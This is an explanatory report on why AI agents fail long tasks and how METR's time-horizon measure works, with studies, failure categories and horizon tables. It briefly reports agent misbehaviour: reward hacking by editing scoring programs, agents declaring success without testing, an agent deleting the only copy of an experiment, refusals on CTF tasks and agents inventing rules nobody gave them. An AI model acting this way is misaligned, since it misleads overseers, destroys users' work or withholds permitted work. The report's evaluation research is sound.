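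In the earlier example of a web server that shows the time, the executor might report success because the server starts. The auditor would request the page and find the wrong time, so the subtask would stay open. This arrangement deals with untested solutions and unfinished subtasks treated as complete, two of the faults that AISI described in 2024. It also keeps a long record of earlier mistakes out of an executor's context.

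Ma and colleagues compared their scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding scaffold. WeaveBench and OSWorld 2.0 both involve work in ordinary desktop programs, and WeaveBench combines this with command-line work.

| Model | Test | Claude Code alone | With manager and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
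| Qwen 3.7-Plus | OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | part of OSWorld 2.0 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

The gain on WeaveBench is large. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen's success rate tripled, but only from three tasks to nine out of 108, so most of the difficulty there came from problems the new scaffold did not fix. The new scaffold also keeps separate records, checks the work independently and makes additional calls to the model. The comparison changes all of these together, and any of them could have contributed to the gains.

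*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. Normally an agent that has gone wrong can only take further actions, even if it has deleted an important file or built an hour's work on a bad decision. The scaffold saves the agent's context and files before every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point, writes a note about what it has learned and continues from there with its files restored.

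The experiment used 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After every submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Agents that carried on without restarting or rewinding were the first to stop improving. Restarting with notes from previous attempts raised both models' final success rates, and rewinding raised them further. GPT-5.4 performed much worse when a separate program blocked unsafe actions.

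Because the test itself pointed out errors, the experiment mostly measures how well agents repair mistakes, and it is weaker evidence of how well they notice mistakes without help. Rewinding also restores only files in the working folder, and Zhuang and colleagues note that it cannot undo a network request or a change to an outside service.

More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair began to struggle at four disks, far fewer than one copy working alone. The two mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution. According to Chen and colleagues, one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems is how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

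### Planning against execution

Models failed on running totals and on the Tower of Hanoi even when they had the plan, so poor execution alone can cause failure on a long task. Planning can be a separate obstacle, as the River Crossing puzzle shows. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Those smaller puzzles have very few valid solutions, and the model has to search for one, whereas the solution for 100 pairs repeats a simple pattern.

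Software projects make both demands. Meyerson and colleagues could correct errors one move at a time because they knew in advance what counted as a step. Someone building a web application has to divide the project into steps that can be checked, which is a large part of planning it. Plans also depend on accurate records. An agent that wrongly believes its database works will choose its next step on that assumption. The manager in *LongHorizon-Harness* chooses each new subtask from checked facts, so more accurate records improve its plans as well as its execution.

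The failures AISI described in 2024 resemble the execution failures in these experiments more than the failed searches in River Crossing, so execution errors probably caused most of them. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments gave the 2024 models a correct plan for AISI's long tasks.

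## What the records of failed runs show

Tests using running totals and puzzles show that poor execution can ruin a long task, but they don't measure how often this happens in realistic work. Transcripts of failed attempts are more direct evidence, if someone can find where the agent went wrong among dozens or hundreds of steps.

### How transcript analysis works

Two agents can score zero on the same task for different reasons, and you can only tell why by reading the transcripts. Suppose both fail to build a web server. One planned badly and chose a library that cannot do the job. The other chose a suitable one, but the test was broken because the machine lacked a necessary program, and every attempt to start the server returned "command not found".

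*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws on practice at AISI, METR and other organisations. Researchers decide what they want to know, collect the complete runs in a database and read a sample by hand. Runs worth reading include those that hit the token limit, suspiciously quick successes, and failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones. The researchers then turn their question into signals they can count. For example, "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it call a program that was not installed?" Automated checks called scanners search all the runs for these signals. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with faults in the test environment first, because they can distort any conclusion about the agent.

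A scanner can be a keyword search or a language model that reads the transcript. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of CTFs and found agents declining to take steps they described as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few of these refusals but missed others worded differently. *Transect* (2026), a tool for studying transcripts, separates facts recorded by the software, such as the tokens used on each turn, from labels assigned by a model.

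For *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, published in October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges. In about 30% of one model's runs, nearly every message was a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically entered in the tool for submitting flags. The pass rate counted these refusals as failures, although AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never attempted.

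Deciding where an agent went wrong takes judgement, so researchers often have two people label the same runs independently. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels are, since two people guessing at random will sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and c is the share expected by chance, kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who each call half the runs failures would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement of 88.5% gives a kappa of 0.77.

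### Lengthening tasks until agents fail

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks that agents could already do. They measured a task's length by the number of actions a perfect agent would need, so a simple task still counts as short even if an agent flounders on it for 50 actions. By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions. They lengthened some tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, and others by joining several tasks into one.

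The study tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web browsing, command-line work, database queries and simulated robot arm control. On command-line and database tasks, success rates held up at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. On web tasks, they collapsed when the tasks were made only slightly longer. On robot arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three.

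Compounding error alone does not easily explain such a steep drop. If four independent tasks each succeeded 92.6% of the time, all four would succeed 74% of the time. Part of the drop may come from the test's design. The model had to write out all the robot's movements in advance, so it could not see that a cube had slipped and pick it up again. Wang and colleagues also built their web and command-line tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the later decline look larger.

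A language model then sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors, such as choosing the wrong steps or the wrong order, were the most common in every domain. They made up 95% of failures with the robot arms, where the agent's whole job was to write a plan. Command-line work had a more even mix:

| Category | Share of failed command-line runs |
|---|---|
| Planning error | 37% |
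| Misunderstood instruction | 26% |
| Change or error in the environment that the agent did not handle | 17% |
| Memory limitation: information no longer in the context window | 15% |
| False assumption, forgotten instruction or build-up of earlier errors | 5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they break the failures down by domain and by model, not by length, so the size of this shift is unclear. In one chart, memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures, but the figures for the two models imply about 15%. Two people who labelled the same 40 failures agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The labelling model's output matched one person's labels more closely, with a kappa of 0.84. This suggests that the model reproduced one reading of the categories, but it doesn't show that the reading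 was right.

### Finding the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 of command-line tasks, 565 of software repairs and 102 of bioinformatics analyses. The software and command-line agents used models from around 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators looked for the first step at which the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had and that led away from a solution. Reasonable guesses that turned out badly did not count. Two annotators reviewed each run independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether the run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

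In the failed command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median run lasted 24 steps, and the first decisive mistake came at a median of step 7. In the failed software repairs, the median run lasted 23 steps, and that mistake came at a median of step 14, so it often came after the midpoint.

Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes in the software and command-line runs but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Counting every mistake overstates the role of faulty actions, because an agent that has misunderstood a bug will produce many failed commands, and each one counts as a separate mistake.

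Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repairs, agents went wrong on 3% of steps that followed a correct step and 40% of steps that followed a mistake. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. If the chance of a mistake depended only on the previous step, the average streak of mistakes would still last only about two steps. The agent's later decisions could look sensible but still be based on a mistake it hadn't corrected. About 84% of the failed runs in these two domains ended on a step that looked correct.

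After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in about 30% of runs. They recovered in roughly three-quarters of the software repair runs but in fewer than a fifth of the command-line runs, and whether the agent noticed the mistake made almost no difference in either. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback. In software repair, a failing test exposes the error and a passing test confirms the fix, even if the agent never works out what it did wrong.

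In 43% of the failed runs, annotators found no single decisive mistake, and Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. Their argument that long tasks fail mainly because a single early mistake goes uncorrected therefore describes only part of their data.

Finding where runs go wrong can help pick out the successful ones. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes, then used it to choose among several attempts at each task. The attempts it chose succeeded on 90.2% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, they succeeded on 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for single attempts by the best agent. When Gemini 3.0 Flash, an ordinary model, chose instead, the figure was 77.4%, only three tasks fewer.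 The benefit is substantial on command-line tasks but slight on software repairs, and it requires paying for several attempts.

Transcripts can also show harm in runs that passed. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room.

### Information lost over long histories

A model can fail to use an earlier decision because the decision has dropped out of the context window, but it can also fail to use one that is still there. A larger window helps only in the first case.

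*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes evidence that agents often overlook information they still have. Web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks succeeded on less than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer interaction history, even though the relevant information was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. In long software conversations, agents reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries, which lengthened the history and made the useful parts harder to find.

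The two sets of labelled runs differ in how common such losses are. Wang and colleagues attributed 15% of command-line failures to memory limitations alone. Rahman and colleagues put only 1.2% of mistakes in their memory category, and the share stayed low even in the last third of a run. Part of the difference comes from how Rahman and colleagues labelled mistakes. They counted an ignored instruction as a planning mistake and ignored evidence as a reasoning mistake, although either can begin with lost information. Their software and command-line runs also averaged only about 30 steps, probably too few to fill a context window in most cases.

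*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on desktop work that can take hundreds of steps, reports that newer models lose details. In one task, an agent read the accounting rules, checked the bank charges and submitted an expense report, but lost exact reimbursement details as it moved between programs.

### Six recurring failures

These studies and AISI's transcripts use different categories, but six kinds of failure recur and matter for software work:

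- Lost constraints: the user forbids any change to the payment tables, and 100 steps later the agent deletes an index from one of them while tidying the database.
- Repeated failed actions: an installation command fails because the agent lacks permission, and the agent runs the same command five more times.
- Early declaration of success: the agent builds a login page and reports that the whole web application is finished, although users still cannot reset their passwords.
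- Drift from the goal: in one run that Wang and colleagues recorded, the agent was writing a list of text files and their sizes. After two commands went wrong, it counted the files in an unrelated system folder and submitted that number as its answer.
- Poor testing: the agent checks that a web server starts but not that the page is correct.
- Wrong first diagnosis: a page loads slowly because of a database query, but the agent blames the images and spends the run compressing them.

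One failure often leads to another. When the agent that blames the images compresses them, the page stays just as slow. The agent may then compress them further, or skip the speed test and report that the problem is solved.

In its 2024 notes on long tasks, AISI described poor testing and early declarations of success. It also described agents failing to correct early mistakes, which could include wrong diagnoses. Some agents invented constraints, obeying rules that nobody had given them, which is the reverse of losing constraints. AISI did not mention drift or repeated actions, but the notes were brief, so this is weak evidence that the 2024 agents avoided either.

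### Which failures have become rarer

Repeated failed actions have declined the most clearly. Loops were once common enough that *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) listed them among its standard reasons for ending a run. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR labelled 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent using o1, an early reasoning model. Repeated failed actions caused more than a third of the GPT-4 failures but two of the o1 failures. Loops still occur in some models. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found them in 60 of 119 failures by a Qwen model in one setup.

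Newer agents also give up on security puzzles less often. AISI scanned attempts at ten CTFs that no model had solved. Three older models wrote in 20% to 60% of their messages that the task was impossible, that they needed more information or that the user should take over. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never did.

Stopping too soon has been a more persistent problem. In METR's sample, a quarter of GPT-4's failures and half of o1's came from abandoning the task prematurely, which includes submitting an answer without checking it. In *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 correctly reported the fare and arrival time for a taxi but stopped before pressing the final button to book it. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked their work poorly, lost details and drifted. More recent models still fail often on some long tasks. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term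 personal assistants, Claude Fable completed 208 of 576 targets. Desktop, phone and assistant tasks are an imperfect guide to software work, where tests and error messages give agents more feedback.

A problem can account for a larger share of failures even as it becomes less frequent. Suppose an old model fails 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by stopping too soon, and a new model fails 20, 10 of them for that reason. The share has doubled from 25% to 50%, but the number of these failures has fallen by a third. METR also noted that o1 may have failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

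### How far to trust the labels

Broad categories of mistakes are more reliable than narrow ones. When two language models classified the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues' annotators had found, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for the ten broad families but only 0.30 for the 88 specific types. Whether a mistake counts as poor testing or as declaring success too early, for example, is partly a matter of judgment. Simple rules can also misclassify actions. In *iOSWorld*, a rule that flagged three nearly identical actions in a row as a loop also flagged harmless scrolling.

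The first visible mistake in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Annotators marked a first mistake in 44% of the software repairs that succeeded, so many such mistakes don't prevent success. The cause can also come earlier. An agent might misread a log at step 3 without writing anything about it, then edit the wrong file at step 9, and the annotator would mark step 9 as the first mistake. A stronger test would restart the run just before the suspected mistake, correct it and see whether the agent succeeds. AISI lists questions of this kind as future work.

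Language models are much cheaper labellers than people, but they make many errors. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact first mistake in 27% of failed software repairs and 32% of failed command-line runs. Detecting that a run had failed was easier. On software repairs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. In a separate exercise on the safety of agents' behaviour, AISI reported that two model judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages.

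## How human working time is used to measure AI agents

METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which gives a common scale for comparing failures as different as a Linux repair and a web application. Transcripts can explain why an agent failed, but they don't provide such a scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the scale and the time horizon in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR found that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. A horizon is also easier to picture than a percentage score, since most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in two hours.

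### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that checks whether the answer passes. Nguyen and Fithian give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. One of the longer tasks is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

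METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task typically has about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

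Next, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times, according to METR's description of its method, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. An agent can also pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, for example by editing the scoring program instead of solving the problem. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs, and several people review them before anyone changes a score. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens.

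The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(−β). A fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so 16 variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

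Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate s:

t = h / 2^(ln(s/(1 − s))/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. For an 80% success rate, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. The task must therefore be 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, which is about 24 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

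| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This agent fails one in seven 15-minute tasks and completes almost a quarter of eight-hour tasks. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, so two agents with equal 50% horizons can differ a lot in reliability.

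The curve summarizes results but does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the method with exponential decay, the assumption behind Ord's half-life model. Both approaches ranked the AI models in nearly the same order. The paper treats horizons as specific to the benchmark, since they depend on which problems it contains and which people set the human times.

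### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and an agent usually finishes them faster. METR explains that agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write in one go what a person would write in stages and need to look up less. METR also doesn't count work as one long task if many people could divide it among themselves, such as a thousand one-hour problems or a search through ten million words for a single fact.

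METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor, unfamiliar with the project, could finish in two hours. Suppose a contractor needs 90 minutes to understand the code and 30 minutes to repair it. The engineer who maintains that code might need only the 30 minutes, but the task still counts as two hours long. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

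A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the test. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. The measure fails for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried it on questions about videos, human time correlated only weakly with the models' success.

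Users also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than an agent's horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly if mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

### The task suites

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources: RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems; HCAST, a larger and more varied set; and 66 short tasks that METR wrote to measure weaker models. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR made most of the removals and revisions because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat.

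| | 2025 suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with times measured on people | 6 | 5 |

The last row shows a serious weakness. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but 26 of the 31 have estimated lengths. Across the whole suite, METR has no valid human time for 29% of tasks, usually because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. A researcher, sometimes with an expert's help, estimates their length instead.

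Changing the suite also changed the scores. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although GPT-5's rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a fixed rule for choosing them. It moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source framework, at the same time, but this had a smaller effect. Zhao points out that the new suite is not an independent check on the old one, because they share 155 tasks.

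A handful of tasks can have a large effect on one model's time horizon. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, so models could have seen them in training. Alexander Barry tested the effect of leaving them out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 analysis for METR. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them, and it also did unusually well on optimisation problems in other tests. The most likely explanation is that a few influential tasks suited this model.

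METR's choice of tasks could also bias the results. Kwa says that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two. Developers can train models on any problem that a program can score, so automatically scored tests tend to favour the work that developers train models on most.

METR extended its tests again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Estimating how long a task takes requires much less work than timing people on it, because four attempts at a 40-hour task would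 take 160 hours of skilled work, and some might fail.

The update also included open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored these tests found none useful. A program can't easily score this kind of work, so it doesn't fit the standard method.

### Errors in the human times

The fitted curve treats the human time for each task as exact. Barry measured how wrong those times might be by comparing different people's times on the same task, and comparing researchers' advance estimates with the times people later took. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore plausibly take anywhere from two to 32 hours. Averaging reduces the error, and if the errors are independent,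 the geometric mean of four attempts should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length in 80% of cases.

Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest time estimates are more likely to be overestimated, and many are probably shorter than their labels suggest. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

Barry used a technique called SIMEX to estimate the size of this effect. It adds random errors to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes as the errors grow, and extends that trend backwards to estimate what the horizon would be with no errors. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the estimated horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. Barry put little weight on the exact figure and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, he treated every task longer than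 eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task would probably take that person more than six hours, but METR discards the attempt. Kwa defends this choice by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but accepts that counting failures would increase the estimated task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failures and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

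In the same reanalysis, including the uncertainty in human times made the error bars 14% wider. The reanalysis also tested the effect of METR's times all being too long or all too short, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. This raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times, the number of months the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

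Doubling times depend on the ratio between horizons, so they stay accurate if METR misjudges the length of every task by the same factor. If every task really takes half as long as METR estimates, every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The doubling time will be wrong if the error grows with task length. Suppose METR measures an increase from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. If it has overestimated only the long tasks, and the later horizon is really eight hours, there were three doublings in the same period and the true doubling time is a third longer than the measured one.

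METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this problem, because most long tasks have no human times to check against. ErnestScribbler raised another version of it, that METR may have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The available data were not enough to test this.

### The shape of the curve

METR found a mistake in its fitting program and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The program had been penalising steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. This matters most for strong models, which succeed at most of the tasks in the suite. For example, if a model completes 75% of eight-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at about 19 hours with a slope of 0.9 per doubling of task length, but at about 28 hours with a slope of 0.6. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It also raised 80% horizons,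 which the shallow curves had made too short.

Careless failures on easy tasks can distort the slope in the same way. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

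Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the results were within METR's published error bars. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which suggests the suite has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

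Nguyen and Fithian started from that version and questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between the logarithm of human time and AI difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it was flat. Their estimates scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of how well each predicted results on unseen task families.

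The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimate is outside METR's 95% confidence interval. The strongest models' curves hardly change. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated ability scores for the models without converting them into human time. When rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its values in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since the fitting does not use release dates.

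In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis makes the more general objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Going from 30 minutes to an hour need not be the same improvement as going from eight hours to 16, even though both are doublings. Nguyen and Fithian's curve partly answers this objection, because it shows where equal ratios of human time mean roughly equal increases in difficulty. The curve covers tasks of up to 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that the pattern continues beyond that.

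Extrapolating the trend is even riskier. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable models of progress to the version 1.1 data. They matched the existing results about equally well but produced very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten, far more than the factor of two that Barry found among alternative curves.

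### Why saturation widens the error bars

A suite is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. If a model passed every task, METR could not measure its horizon, because the results would not show where its success rate falls to 50%. Version 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of how often a strong model would succeed on very long tasks.

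METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws task families from the task suite, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and it can draw the same item more than once. It fits a curve to the results of those runs, records the horizon and repeats the process many times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of those horizons.

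With so few long tasks, some draws include mainly the ones that the model solved. The curve then stays high and falls to 50% only at lengths far beyond the longest task. Draws that make the model look weak have a smaller effect, because the suite's many shorter tasks constrain the curve. The interval therefore extends mostly upwards. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

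Adding long tasks narrows the interval. With the 2025 suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and with version 1.1 it was 2.3 times. But the improvement soon disappeared as models got stronger. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

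The suite is also too small to measure very high reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

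## How far the limit moved between 2024 and 2026

When AISI ran its tests in April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the strongest public models. On version 1.1 of METR's suite, GPT-4 has a 50% time horizon of under four minutes. By November 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of the best models at about a working week. The error ranges are wide for the longest time horizons, so the overall rise is much more certain than any one recent figure.

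### The measured horizons

The table gives software results first, then cyber results. METR published most of the version 1.1 figures in January 2026, before it corrected its fitting program in March, so those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. Dates are the models' release months, except in the last three software rows, which give the months of METR's estimates.

| Model | Date | Suite | Success rate | Horizon | 95% range |
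|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Software, 2025 suite | 50% | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min |
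| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Software, 2025 suite | 80% | 25 min | 8 to 65 min |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Software 1.1 | 50% | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 16 h or more | unreliable above 16 h |
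| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Software 1.1 | 50% | 11.3 h, with cheating scored as failure | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nov 2026 | Software, longer suite | none given | about a working week | none given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | Cyber, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 min | none given |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | Cyber, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | too long to measure well | very wide upwards |

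Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model in the table with a 50% horizon above four hours, the minimum length of AISI's long tasks in 2024. It came out about 18 months after AISI published its results. AISI's longest tasks were 20 hours long, about half a working week. The horizons in the table are fairly comparable with AISI's task lengths, because METR supplied all but one of AISI's long tasks.

The horizon grew by a factor of 12 in the nine months from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by another factor of 12 in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. The second rise probably reflects a larger gain in ability, because most of the first was within the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks differ little in difficulty.

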